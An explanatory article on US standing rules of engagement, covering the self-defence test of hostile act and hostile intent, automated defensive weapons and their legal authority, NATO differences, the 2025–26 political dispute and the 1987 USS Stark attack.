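# Standing Rules of Engagement, Force Protection and Automated Defensive Fire

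## What standing rules of engagement are

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that set out when, where, how and against whom a military may use force. Nearly every modern military issues them. Soldiers on the ground usually see them on a pocket card that lists a few permissions and prohibitions, condensed from a much longer and usually classified part of the commander's operations order. Standing rules of engagement (SROE) are a permanent baseline that applies in peace and war, even before anyone has written rules for a particular mission. The core of the US version, much of which is public, is a unit commander's right and obligation to defend the unit.

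A warship may have a minute or less to respond to a missile that appears over the horizon, so navies and armies have weapons that can detect an object, classify it as a threat and fire with little human action at the moment of firing. Someone still needs authority for that shot, and it comes from the same standing rules that cover a sentry with a rifle.

### Law, policy and the needs of the operation

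ROE draw on three sources, which Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* describes as distinct but overlapping. One is international law, which sets the minimum standard. The Geneva Conventions and the principles behind them (distinguishing fighters from civilians, military necessity, proportionality, avoiding unnecessary suffering) bind a force whatever its government prefers, and no commander can lawfully write a rule that violates them.

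National policy is usually much stricter than the law of armed conflict requires, so a soldier can break the ROE without breaking the law. A government fighting insurgents at the invitation of a host country may forbid certain munitions where the law would allow them, or limit how long a unit can hold a suspect. In a war against a comparable power, the same government may let troops fire on contact with a designated enemy and let fairly junior commanders use heavy weapons without asking permission. The ROE also depend on the operation, including which armed groups count as the enemy, which partner forces US units may protect, and what is practical given the terrain and the enemy's habits.

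Operations staff lead the drafting of the rules, and lawyers assist them. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a manual for military lawyers, urges lawyers to learn weapons and planning systems and operators to learn the legal limits, so that both "speak the same language".

Standing rules of engagement stay in force until someone rescinds them, whereas rules for one mission are written for a particular place, adversary and purpose, and lapse or change when the mission does. Mission rules always build on the standing rules. A theatre commander modifies the standing rules, and each headquarters below modifies what it receives. Just Security quotes Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer, counting "as many as nine subordinate levels" of such amplification. The rules on a soldier's card fall within those set at every level above.

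### The US instruction

The US standing rules are an instruction, CJCSI 3121.01B, from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The first version appeared in 1994, the second on 15 January 2000, and the current one on 13 June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released the fullest public copy to John Greenewald, who runs The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents. The copy's cover marks the instruction as current as of June 2008.

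The secretary of defence approves the rules, the chairman issues them, and the Joint Staff's operations directorate maintains them. The 2005 revision reflected a reorganisation of the regional and strategic commands. It also added a second set of rules, the standing rules for the use of force (SRUF), which had been scattered across several directives.

The SROE generally apply abroad and the SRUF at home, but the type of task also matters. Air and maritime defence of the homeland falls under the SROE even inside US territory, and guard and police duty on a US base falls under the SRUF even overseas. Unless the secretary directs otherwise, a fighter pilot defending the airspace over Ohio works under the SROE, while a military policeman at the gate of a base in Germany works under the SRUF, though German law might restrict what the policeman can do.

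Both sets of rules preserve a unit's right of self-defence in nearly the same words, but they differ on almost everything else. Under the SRUF, force is normally a last resort and should be the minimum necessary. Troops may use deadly force only when lesser means have failed or cannot reasonably be used. A weapon or tactic that the SRUF do not already approve needs the secretary's consent.

The SROE reverse that presumption. They are "fundamentally permissive": a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic available to accomplish the mission, unless a superior has restricted it or reserved the decision. For self-defence the wording is just as broad and covers all necessary means available. A ship's captain therefore needs no line in the SROE naming the ship's automatic gun. As far as these rules go, silence is permission. (A separate Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons adds its own conditions.)

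### Self-defence and the mission

The main distinction in the SROE is between force used in self-defence and force used to accomplish the mission. Units may use force in self-defence against a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of imminent force). Unit commanders always have the right and obligation to defend their own units and other US forces in the vicinity. Only the president or the secretary of defence may authorise US units to defend foreign forces or foreign civilians, which the instruction calls collective self-defence.

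Mission accomplishment covers the force a unit uses to do what its superiors sent it to do, and those superiors can widen or narrow that authority. A destroyer under attack by drones can shoot down a drone heading towards it in self-defence without anyone's permission, but it would ordinarily need mission authority to bomb the depot where the other side stores its drones.

Nobody can take away a unit commander's right to defend the unit. The instruction treats a soldier's personal self-defence as a subset of the unit's, so the commander may limit it, for instance by ordering everyone to hold fire until told otherwise.

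### Declared hostile forces and supplemental measures

Two devices adapt the baseline rules to a specific operation. One is the declaration of a hostile force. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US units may engage it without first observing a hostile act or hostile intent. Such a force can include civilian groups, paramilitary groups and terrorists as well as regular armies.

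Once a force has been declared hostile, the operator no longer has to judge what an aircraft is doing, only whether it belongs to that force. The operator can therefore fire sooner, but the decision depends almost entirely on identification, so a wrong label on a radar track does more damage than it would have before the declaration.

Supplemental measures are the other device. These are numbered additions that grant or limit a particular use of force, and the numbers show who may approve them:

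| Numbers | Who may approve | An example legible in the released text |
|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | Secretary of defence | 009: protecting designated third-country nationals during an evacuation |
| 100–199 | Combatant commanders (the four-star heads of regional and functional commands), unless the secretary withholds the power | 110: using riot control agents to protect a task force |
| 200 and above | Subordinate commanders, unless a superior withholds the power | 257: staying a set distance from a coast |

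The instruction includes sample messages that show how the system works. Two US allies, "Purple" and "Yellow", are fighting over a border, and the regional command wants its ships to stay neutral. It sends them measure 257 with "50 NM" filled in, which keeps them fifty nautical miles off both coasts. It also sends measure 340, limited to US merchant ships, which they are to warn away. When the fighting dies down and "Orange" forces seem likely to restart it, a second message drops the fifty-mile limit and orders the ships to watch Orange's forces and warn them off, using all means short of armed force. The command changes the ships' permissions by changing a few numbered measures, without rewriting the standing rules.

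A rule's number and its meaning are each unclassified on their own, but together they are confidential. This is one reason outsiders rarely know which rules a given ship was under.

Commanders at every level may tighten rules that the secretary has approved, but they must notify the secretary of each restriction as soon as practicable. The instruction gives no reason for this requirement. Presumably the secretary wants to know when a commander has taken away an authority that the troops were meant to have.

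### What the public copy leaves out

The Joint Staff found 140 pages for Greenewald's request, and the department withheld parts of them under the exemption for classified military plans, weapons, systems and operations. The general definitions are unredacted. Most of the redactions are in the operational enclosures, and several of them matter a great deal for automated defence.

In the maritime enclosure, the examples of actions that might demonstrate hostile intent are missing after the sentence that introduces them. A line on when "missile capable aircraft" may display hostile intent breaks off at the word "when". The air enclosure has the same gap for airborne objects and for threats from the ground to aircraft. It also lacks the conditions under which aircrews may engage an airborne object, and those under which an area air defence commander, the officer who runs air defence across a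 region, may direct an engagement. In the supplemental measures, nothing is legible under the heading for air defence. The paragraph on who may declare a force hostile is blank.

Most of the cautions were released. The air enclosure, for example, still lists reasons to hesitate before firing at an aircraft, including that it may be civilian, in distress or lost. An outside reader can study the general test for firing and many of the reasons for doubt, but cannot see which speeds, headings or radar emissions the military treats as signs of attack. The obvious reason for keeping these indicators secret is that an opponent who knew them could stay just short of them or imitate them. The secrecy also prevents anyone outside the system from checking a weapon's settings against the rule they are supposed to implement.

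### Force protection and automated defensive fire

Force protection means measures to prevent or reduce hostile action against a military's own people, equipment and facilities. The SROE use the term repeatedly, usually paired with antiterrorism, but its definition is in the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. Most force protection involves no shooting. For example, the SRUF let troops search detained people and their vehicles as a force protection measure. But the SRUF also let Navy vessels in US waters fire warning shots over the water when there is no other reasonable way to learn what an approaching boat's crew intends.

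Force protection is a purpose, served by walls, searches, patrols and jamming as well as by guns, while self-defence is a legal authority to use force. An automated defensive response involves both, because a commander switches on a machine to protect the force and the machine fires under the commander's right of self-defence.

In an automated defensive response, a radar or other sensor first detects an object. Software then opens a track, a record of the object's position, speed, height and presumed identity, and updates it with each new measurement. It compares the track with stored criteria, such as whether the object is closing fast and whether its path will end at the ship. If the track meets the criteria, the system assigns a weapon, computes an aiming point and either recommends firing or fires. The Phalanx gun on many US warships, which has its own radar, can complete this sequence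 in seconds once its crew has put it in automatic mode.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by how much of this sequence a person controls. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that a person has selected. A homing missile is semi-autonomous if a pilot chooses the target aircraft, even though the missile steers itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human action. This last class formally includes supervised weapons, but people tend to call a weapon "autonomous" only if it has no supervisor.

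The classes describe how a weapon is operated more than its hardware. An air defence system that waits for its operator to approve each shot is semi-autonomous, but it becomes operator-supervised if it is switched during a watch to fire on its own while the operator monitors it. The labels are also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that the Pentagon is pushing to add AI to its weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommends updating the definitions instead of replacing them. The SROE predate both the classes and the dispute. Their released parts contain no separate rule for machines that fire by themselves, and address only the commanders who use them.

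### The Sanremo Handbook and NATO

Other countries mostly keep their rules secret, so the best public guide to general practice is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*. Dennis Mandsager, a professor at the US Naval War College, started the project, and the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, Italy, supported it. Commander Alan Cole of Britain's Royal Navy and several co-authors prepared the text over three years, drawing on workshops, multinational exercises and experts from different regions. They wrote it for any nation to use in training or operations. Unlike CJCSI 3121.01B, which is an order, the handbook is not binding. It offers model rules that a country can use to write its own.

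NATO's rules lie somewhere in between. The alliance has a catalogue of numbered measures, the Military Committee document MC 362/1, from which a commander requests what an operation needs. The North Atlantic Council, where all member governments sit, approves the requests. The catalogue resembles the American supplemental measures, but the two systems differ greatly on self-defence, which NATO leaves to each member's national law. American doctrine treats force against hostile intent as self-defence, which is always permitted. Some allies hold that the ROE must first authorise such force if an attack is not yet imminent. Frigates from two members in the same task group may therefore have different permissions to fire on the same aircraft.

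The US instruction requires US units under a multinational commander to follow that force's ROE for the mission if the secretary of defence has so ordered, but they keep the American right of self-defence. If the two appear to conflict, the unit refers the question up the US chain of command and operates under US rules until it receives an answer. The unclassified opening enclosure of the SROE exists partly so that American officers can give it to allies as a basis for common rules.

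### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made ROE, normally a subject for specialists, a political issue. Early in his tenure he eased the rules on airstrikes and special operations raids, and when CBS News reported the change he replied "Correct". In September 2025 he told generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that the military would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement", which he called "politically correct and overbearing". He used the phrase again on 2 March 2026, at a Pentagon briefing on the war with Iran, and eleven days later promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies". Refusing quarter means killing those who surrender, which is a war crime, and Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts asked whether he was in effect calling for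 one.

His defenders point to results. The Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US* cites General Alex Grynkewich, then the Joint Staff's director of operations, who credited the looser restrictions with a faster tempo of strikes in the spring 2025 campaign against the Houthis, the Iranian-aligned armed group in Yemen. Grynkewich was in a position to know, but a faster tempo does not show that the strikes achieved more.

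*Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* makes a more careful version of the complaint. Troops find ROE maddening when the rules are complicated, change often or come without explanation, and over-cautious rules can endanger them. But the problem is often ambiguity, which fewer rules would not fix. The article also gives a counterexample to the idea that restraint loses wars. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal tightened the standards for air-to-ground fire in Afghanistan, and later military analysis linked his directive to a fall in civilian casualties from airpower.

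The critics worry more about the actions that accompanied the phrase than about the phrase itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) responded to the March briefing the same day, saying that Hegseth had replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, abolished "civilian environment teams" and other bodies meant to limit harm to civilians, and rolled back restrictions on antipersonnel landmines. That month he also ordered an overhaul of the services' legal offices. Some current and former military lawyers saw this as an attempt to escape accountability, according to Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026). Lawyers help write and interpret ROE, so replacing the lawyers can change how the rules work even if the wording stays the same.

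Messages within the military have been mixed. On 26 May 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs US operations in the Middle East, told his forces in a memo that the law of armed conflict was "not a constraint on our lethality" and was a source of their legitimacy. His spokesman called the memo a general reminder.

None of this has visibly changed the standing text. The Joint Staff's list of current directives in January 2026 still carried the 2005 version, and the article on Hegseth's "stupid rules" line, written after the March briefing, still treated that version as the baseline. It is also not obvious that Hegseth's complaint applies to defensive fire. CBS News notes that US Africa Command divides its airstrikes into deliberate and defensive ones, and that the deliberate ones go through layers of vetting and legal review. The 2005 rules already allowed a captain to fire on an incoming missile.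 Any loosening of the rules for automated defences since then could have come through supplemental measures, declarations of hostile forces or theatre rules, nearly all of which are classified.

The standing rules also have critics with no stake in this dispute. Colonel Gary Corn argued years earlier, in the law review article *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense*, for "recalibrating" the SROE's rules on the use of force, including self-defence.

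## The test for firing in self-defence

The definitions and guidelines for defensive fire, which Corn wants to recalibrate, take up less than two pages in the copy that the Department of Defense released. The same wording applies to a rifleman at a roadblock and to the captain of a cruiser.

### Hostile act, hostile intent and imminence

Either a hostile act or hostile intent can trigger self-defence. A hostile act is the use of force against the United States, its military, or other people and property that US authorities have designated. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them.

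Force used directly to stop US forces from carrying out their mission or duties also counts as a hostile act, and the threat of such force counts as hostile intent. A foreign crew that uses force to stop a US ship from recovering a lost nuclear weapon from the seabed commits a hostile act, even if it puts nobody's life at risk.

People can usually observe a hostile act, such as a missile launch or a shell landing, but they have to infer hostile intent, and the inference depends on what "imminent" means. Under the SROE definition, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous." Someone at any level may judge whether the use of force is imminent, based on all the facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time.

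"Any level" means that a junior officer on watch can conclude that an attack is coming without calling a headquarters. Because the test refers to facts known at the time, the officer is not judged on what emerges later. A crew that shoots down a harmless aircraft may still have met the test if what it knew pointed to an attack, though whether anyone is liable is a separate question. The wording is less clear about whose knowledge counts. "US forces" could mean the officer, the ship or the whole military. If a command centre ashore holds a flight plan that never reached the ship, it is unclear from the released text whether that fact was "known".

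The sentence about immediacy is the most disputed part of the test. Earlier editions of the SROE left "imminent" undefined, and Corn says officers generally took it to mean an immediate threat. The 2005 edition added the present definition, which sets no outer limit. The instruction's enclosure on counterdrug operations has a tighter definition, under which hostile action is imminent if all available facts indicate that it "is about to occur", a phrase the general definition does not include.

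In *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force*, Trumbull gives a hypothetical case in which armed groups have repeatedly attacked a country's patrols abroad, and its forces learn that the groups' leaders are meeting in an abandoned warehouse. Nothing suggests that another attack is imminent, so the past attacks alone probably do not justify destroying the building in unit self-defence. A real case that Gaston (2017) describes in *When Looks Could Kill* is harder to judge. In March 2016 a US strike killed an estimated 150 alleged al-Shabab fighters at a training camp in Somalia. The United States justified it as self-defence against an imminent planned attack on African Union troops whom US forces were supporting. The main difference between the two cases is intelligence about the timing of an attack, which outsiders could not check.

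### Warning, necessity and proportionality

Three guidelines govern what a unit does once it has found a hostile act or hostile intent. The SROE list de-escalation first. When time and circumstances permit, the unit should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw or stop. The unit need not warn if there is no time.

Under the written rules, a warning goes to someone who has already shown hostile intent, but in practice it also helps to establish that intent. If a pilot doesn't respond to three radio calls, the ship's captain can weigh that as evidence of hostile intent, but the inference is sound only if the pilot heard the calls.

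Under the SROE, necessity exists whenever a hostile act occurs or a force demonstrates hostile intent. Read literally, this adds nothing to the decision to open fire, because a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent is already the trigger for self-defence. The commander's handbook on naval law that the U.S. Marine Corps (2022) issues jointly with the Navy and the Coast Guard defines necessity more strictly, as having "no other effective means" of countering the threat. If a captain could defeat a hostile drone by jamming its control link, shooting it down would meet the SROE's definition but might not meet the handbook's.

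Under the SROE, the authority to use force in self-defence lasts only while the other side continues its hostile act or continues to show hostile intent. A unit may pursue an attacker on the same condition.

Proportionality allows enough force to respond decisively. The response may exceed the attack in means and intensity, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what is required. A warship can therefore answer rifle fire from a speedboat with a cannon, but it has to stop firing if the speedboat stops fighting.

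The instruction warns readers not to confuse proportionality in self-defence with attempts to minimise collateral damage in offensive operations. In the law of armed conflict, proportionality compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage of an attack, but in self-defence it compares the response with the threat. The number of passengers aboard an airliner is therefore not a factor in this guideline. Protection for those passengers has to come earlier, when someone decides what the aircraft is and what it is doing.

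### No checklist for intent

The maritime and air enclosures tell commanders to judge hostile intent from the available information, including intelligence, political and military factors, and technological capabilities. Both state: "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent." The appendix on space operations contains a chart of indicators, now blacked out, but cautions that the chart is not meant to be a checklist.

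Whether an action is an attack or a chore can depend on where it happens, as Gaston found in interviews about Afghanistan. Digging beside a road could mean planting a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch. A German commander reminded junior soldiers that a man on a mobile phone might be reporting their position or calling his mother.

But soldiers who rely on judgement without a list can also interpret hostile intent very broadly. One former senior US commander, who had led training in Afghanistan, thought that a woman who shone a light on soldiers breaking into her home at night was showing hostile intent, because "You're illuminating me to the enemy". Many other soldiers considered the case a grey area. A US Defense Department study that Gaston cites found that mistaken perceptions of hostile intent were among the leading causes of civilian casualties in the Afghanistan war.

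The alternative is to name a behaviour in advance and treat it as a threat. The Pentagon has done this for drones in the United States. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that guidance Hegseth signed in December 2025 deems unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility a threat and lets commanders engage drones beyond a base's fence line. Guards applying it do not have to predict an attack. Under the SROE, by contrast, a drone that only films a ship has not used force, and someone must still decide whether it is threatening to use force or helping someone else to do so.

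For objects in the air, the Department of Defense released a list of another kind, consisting of things to consider before using force in self-defence:

- difficulties of identification, both visual and electronic
- the presence of civilian aircraft, which have special treatment under international law and the SROE
- the need to give defectors safe passage
- the possibility that the aircraft is in distress, or that its crew does not know where it is
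- whether the object is an aircraft or an unmanned aerial vehicle
- the possibility that the crew has lost control to hijackers, or that the object is derelict

The list is open-ended and assigns no weights to its entries. For instance, it is unclear whether the entry on unmanned vehicles favours firing or holding fire. Shooting down a drone kills no crew, but nobody on board can hear a warning. Defectors are the hardest entry to apply, because a defecting pilot may arrive in an enemy warplane, fly straight towards US forces and stay off the radio so that his own side does not notice.

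The same enclosure requires US forces to identify any unknown object in or approaching defended airspace by whatever means they have: sight, radio, flight plans, electronic interrogation and track analysis. When feasible, a fighter should go up to identify the object by sight. Its pilot should take every precaution to avoid startling the other crew and fly as if making a routine check.

### An aircraft that does not answer

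Suppose a US destroyer is in international waters off a country with which the United States has tense but peaceful relations. Nobody has declared any force hostile. The ship's radar detects an unidentified aircraft thirty nautical miles away, descending towards the ship at 400 knots. The crew calls it by radio and gets no reply. At that speed the aircraft will be overhead in four and a half minutes, and if it carries an anti-ship missile, it could attack from farther away.

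| Question for the captain | What sensors can supply | What they usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Has it committed a hostile act? | A second object separating from the aircraft | In the first moments, whether that object is a missile |
| Does it threaten imminent force? | Course, speed, height, radar emissions, any reply to electronic interrogation | The pilot's purpose, the state of relations, often the weapons on board |
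| Could there be an innocent explanation? | A civil transponder code, a match with a known air route | Why the radio is silent |
| Is there time to warn it? | Distance and closing speed | Whether the crew can hear |
| Is force still necessary? | A turn or a climb, after a short delay | Whether the turn is a withdrawal or a new approach |
| How much force is enough? | Whether the first shot hit | Whether a damaged aircraft still means to attack |

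The aircraft has not released a weapon, so there is no hostile act and the case depends on intent. The radar's measurements fit an attack, but they would also fit a pilot with a failed engine and a dead radio who is trying to ditch beside the only ship in sight. The lack of a reply does not show which it is, because most of the entries on the list of cautions could account for it: a civilian crew on another frequency, a crew in distress, a hijacked cockpit, a defector or a drone.

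The facts that would most influence a sensible captain may come from sources other than the ship's sensors. That morning's intelligence may have included a warning of an air attack. Or a patrol aircraft from the same country may have flown this profile every afternoon for a month, or an airliner due on a nearby route may be twenty minutes late. The instruction's reference to political and military factors covers such information, but the captain can use it only if someone has passed it to the ship.

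The captain then has little time to de-escalate. The captain can repeat the call on the international distress frequency, fire flares, change course, or ask any fighter already in the air nearby to look at the aircraft. Each unanswered warning strengthens the case for firing but uses up time. When the aircraft is ten miles from the ship, ninety seconds remain. The captain may lose the ship by waiting or shoot down an airliner by firing.

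If the aircraft turns away at ten miles without releasing any weapons, the authority to fire ends, unless other facts show that it is only positioning for another run. If the captain fires, proportionality permits whatever force is needed to stop this aircraft, but not bombing the airfield it came from.

On these facts alone, two competent captains could reach different answers, and the public text would not show which was right. The lines the department withheld include the one that might help most, on when missile-capable aircraft may display hostile intent. The list of cautions is in the enclosure for air operations, and a ship's own enclosure, which is mostly blacked out, may contain a different list. The captain should still weigh the same points, because the general definition calls for an assessment of all known facts.

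The sensors in this example are good at measuring where the aircraft is and when it will arrive, but they are much worse at identifying it and cannot measure why it is coming. A weapon that fires by itself therefore has to use speed and heading as a substitute for intent.

### Article 51 and the *Caroline*

The US definitions reflect an older argument about when a country may strike first. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". On a literal reading, the victim has to wait for the attack. The United States reads "inherent" as preserving a customary right that predates the Charter and also covers imminent attacks. The U.S. Marine Corps handbook argues that requiring a state to absorb an aggressor's "initial, and potentially crippling first strike" would defeat the Charter's purposes.

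The classic statement of that customary right comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*. In 1837 British troops crossed to the American side of the Niagara River and burned the boat, which had carried supporters of a Canadian rebellion. Britain pleaded self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the response must be neither unreasonable nor excessive. Lawyers have used the formula ever since as the test of anticipatory self-defence.

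A missile ten seconds from the hull easily meets Webster's test, but the silent aircraft at thirty miles does not, because the captain still has several minutes to deliberate and several means to choose from. The SROE's looser definition can cover the aircraft. The difference between the two tests therefore matters least for a last-ditch gun, which fires only at things very close to the ship, and most for long-range missiles and early decisions. In this respect, a machine built for the shortest reaction times has the strongest legal justification for firing, provided that the object it detects is real and is a weapon.

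The law is unsettled on how far a state may go beyond Webster. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) presents the results of six years' work by a group of experts who tried to restate the law. Its introduction describes the Charter's provisions as "often brief and vague" and notes that lawyers have consistently debated the meaning of "armed attack" and "self-defense". The American position does have a limit, since the US military's own legal handbook, as Gaston quotes it, treats preventive self-defence against non-imminent threats as illegal. The disagreement is about how much time "imminent" can cover.

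### How allies read hostile intent

American and European forces use the term "hostile intent" to mean different things. Gaston compared US, French, German and British practice in Afghanistan through more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and outside observers. Unlike the United States, the three European countries base a soldier's self-defence on domestic criminal law and limit it to an attack that is under way or immediate. Their troops could still fire at more distant or ambiguous threats, but only under a separate permission in the ROE, and their lawyers counted such fire as offensive force.

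NATO's measures and the SROE use "hostile intent" to mean different things. Measure 421 permits attacks on anyone demonstrating hostile intent "not constituting an imminent attack", and measure 422 does the same for hostile acts that fall short of an actual attack. The SROE define hostile intent as the threat of imminent force. A British officer and an American officer who both report "hostile intent" may therefore be describing different situations. They may also disagree about what "imminent" means, since NATO's rules define it as "manifest, instant, and overwhelming", which is close to Webster's language. A German military lawyer told Gaston that the German notion of self-defence was narrower than the American one "because we require imminence", though the American rules require it too.

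A superior can withhold a permission more easily than a right. British land and aviation units in Afghanistan had measures 421 and 422 as standing permissions from May 2009, so they did not have to request them each time. But to reduce civilian casualties, NATO's command also issued directives from that year limiting offensive force, and these restricted many European soldiers' use of the two measures. The directives did not restrict American troops in the same way, because the same shot counted as self-defence for them. One British soldier complained of fighting with "one hand tied". But an investigator of law-of-war violations told Gaston that the way US troops used self-defence and hostile intent was one of the main causes of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012.

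Gaston studied a land war, and navies may read "immediate" more broadly when the threat is a missile. Still, the NATO and British examples of hostile intent that Gaston collected include moving within range of weapons systems, which is what the silent aircraft is doing. An American captain could treat that as one fact among many and fire on his own authority if the facts together suggested an imminent attack. A European captain who shared NATO's definition would need either a measure already in force or a threat much closer to being carried out. The U.S. Marine Corps handbook warns that allies may have a "separate and distinct legal position" on self-defence.

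### Corn's case against a single test

Corn thinks the American test is wrong because it applies one standard to national, unit and individual self-defence, which he considers different. He traces the mistake to the peacetime rules that the Joint Chiefs wrote for navy ships in 1981, mainly to protect aircraft carriers and their escorts from a surprise Soviet strike. Those rules concerned national self-defence. They didn't need to mention a captain's authority to protect his own ship, which existed independently. In 1986 the Joint Chiefs extended the rules to all US forces, and in 1994 the new SROE applied the same triggers, hostile act and hostile intent, to the defence of any unit.

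Corn's legal objection is that Article 51 governs relations between states. If hungry people rush a food distribution point after an earthquake and threaten the soldier guarding it, nobody has attacked the United States. The soldier may well have to use force, but Article 51 cannot authorise it. Corn instead bases the soldier's power to use force on what criminal lawyers call public authority, under which the state lets its agents use force on its behalf, within limits set by domestic law and human rights law, much as it does with police officers.

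He also argues that the error has practical effects. The US government widened its idea of imminence in its 2002 national security strategy, with terrorist groups and hostile states in mind, and the 2005 SROE applied the wider idea to every platoon. Troops began to use self-defence to justify offensive attacks. In Fallujah in 2004, Marines had orders that declared no force hostile but allowed them to attack anyone openly carrying arms, on the basis that such people were demonstrating a hostile act or intent unless there was evidence to the contrary. In 2010, soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division arrived in Haiti for earthquake relief with habits of self-defence they had learned in Afghanistan.

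The Fallujah example predates the 2005 definition by a year, so the definition cannot have caused it. The pressure of fighting insurgents who looked like civilians seems a more likely cause, and Corn also gives it much of the blame.

He offers an example of a test that could replace the current rules. Troops could use deadly force only when strictly necessary, as a last resort, against a violent act or the imminent threat of one "likely to cause death or grievous bodily harm". The test omits the clause on interference with a mission and the statement that a commander has an independent right to defend the unit. Defence of the unit would become an authority that the state grants and can limit.

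The best argument for a single test is practical. The SROE's drafters wanted uniform training at all levels and warned that badly written rules produce hesitation. With a single test, sailors, pilots and marines all learn the same wording, and nobody has to work out under fire whether an attack is aimed at the country or only at the ship. There is also a legal argument from the scholar Yoram Dinstein, whom Trumbull quotes. He saw a "quantitative but no qualitative difference" between one unit answering an armed attack and a whole military doing so, since the state is acting in both cases.

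Trumbull, a State Department lawyer writing in a private capacity, rejects Dinstein's view and agrees with Corn that a unit's authority to defend itself does not come from Article 51. He derives unit self-defence from customary international law, as a separate right. One reason the distinction matters is that states must report acts of national self-defence to the UN Security Council, and it would be odd to require a report when guards fire tear gas at a mob outside a base. Corn disagrees with Trumbull about the source and calls the evidence for such a customary right "underwhelming".

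Corn's argument is convincing for a platoon guarding food but much weaker for a warship. The single test began as a rule for ships, and it still fits them best. Corn largely concedes this weakness in a footnote, where he accepts that it is reasonable to treat an attack on a Navy ship as an attack on the nation. He also cites the International Court of Justice, which in 2003 did not rule out that mining a single military vessel could trigger a state's right of self-defence.

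Automated defences on land fall between these cases. Suppose a gun protects a small base from a militia's drones. A drone carrying explosives towards a barracks would meet Corn's standard as easily as the present one. A drone diving on an unattended radar might not meet his standard, because his sample wording covers only threats to people. He would leave such cases to additional authorities written for the mission. "Last resort" could also require a crew with enough time to try jamming before firing, if jamming had a real chance of working.

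Corn had worked on a draft revision of the SROE in the chairman's legal office, and in 2016 he described it as under way. The 2005 definitions were still in force ten years later.

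## How force protection is given priority

The present rules do nearly the opposite of what Corn proposes, and allow almost no one to narrow unit self-defence.

### The clauses that put it first

The statement that unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to exercise unit self-defence appears four times, almost unchanged, in the instruction that the Department of Defense released. The word "obligation" is unusual because a private citizen under attack may fight back, run away or give in, whereas a ship's captain has a duty to defend the crew. Most of the cautions about using force are worded less strongly. A unit "should" warn an opponent when there is time, and the entries on the list for airborne objects are factors "to consider". Compliance with the law of armed conflict is mandatory, but the released text contains no matching duty to hold fire when in doubt.

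Supplemental measures can limit individual self-defence and the use of force to accomplish a mission, but not a unit's self-defence. This is inferred from the word "always" in the instruction, since it isn't stated outright in the legible text and much of the enclosure on supplemental measures is redacted. Superiors can still control a unit's exposure to danger. They can keep a ship away from a coast, and under the instruction US forces are to stay out of areas where foreign forces are fighting each other unless someone with authority sends them in.

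Under the US instruction, international agreements "may never be interpreted to limit" the right of self-defence. Its example is status-of-forces agreements, the treaties that set the legal position of troops stationed in another country. Elsewhere, the instruction allows for such agreements and the host country's laws to limit how US forces carry out guard and law enforcement duties. A host government can therefore restrict how American guards search a car, but in the American view no agreement with it can limit their right to shoot back. This rule is addressed to US forces, and the host government may interpret the same treaty differently.

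The right of self-defence also extends to some outsiders, without the approval that collective self-defence normally needs. A warship that rescues people in distress, or helps a vessel under attack by pirates, may defend them as it would defend itself.

The duty to notify the secretary of defence about restrictions on approved rules also favours force protection, because an officer who narrows a rule to protect civilians must report the change but would have nothing to report if the rule were left as it was. Commanders normally report restrictions through the chairman, but when time is short they must notify the secretary and the chairman at the same time. Combatant commanders must also report the supplemental measures they issue on their own authority.

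The released pages on space are more cautious. Before using force to defend a satellite, commanders must give "careful consideration" to how much they know about what is happening in orbit. They should prefer effects that are local, temporary and reversible, and create as little debris as possible. The difference is probably because most satellites have no crew and debris can hit anyone's satellites. The drafters could evidently tie defensive force to the quality of the information behind it, but they did not do so in the general rules for self-defence.

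### The attack on the USS *Stark*

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 American sailors. The crew had seen the aircraft on radar and radioed it twice without getting an answer. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired.

Iraq was then at war with Iran, and its air force was attacking ships that traded with Iran. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions and hit 40 ships in the previous nine months, but neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked a US warship. American forces were in the Gulf to protect states that supported the Iraqi war effort. The article suggests that those aboard had little reason to see an Iraqi aircraft as a threat.

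The pilot probably did not know what he was attacking. Iraq said that he believed his target was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign shipping, where Iraq treated any vessel as hostile. The Pentagon said that tracking data from the *Stark*, a radar plane and two other ships put the frigate 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Either way, a captain who assessed Iraq's intentions would have correctly concluded that Iraq did not want to fight the US Navy, but that would not have protected the ship from a pilot who misidentified his target.

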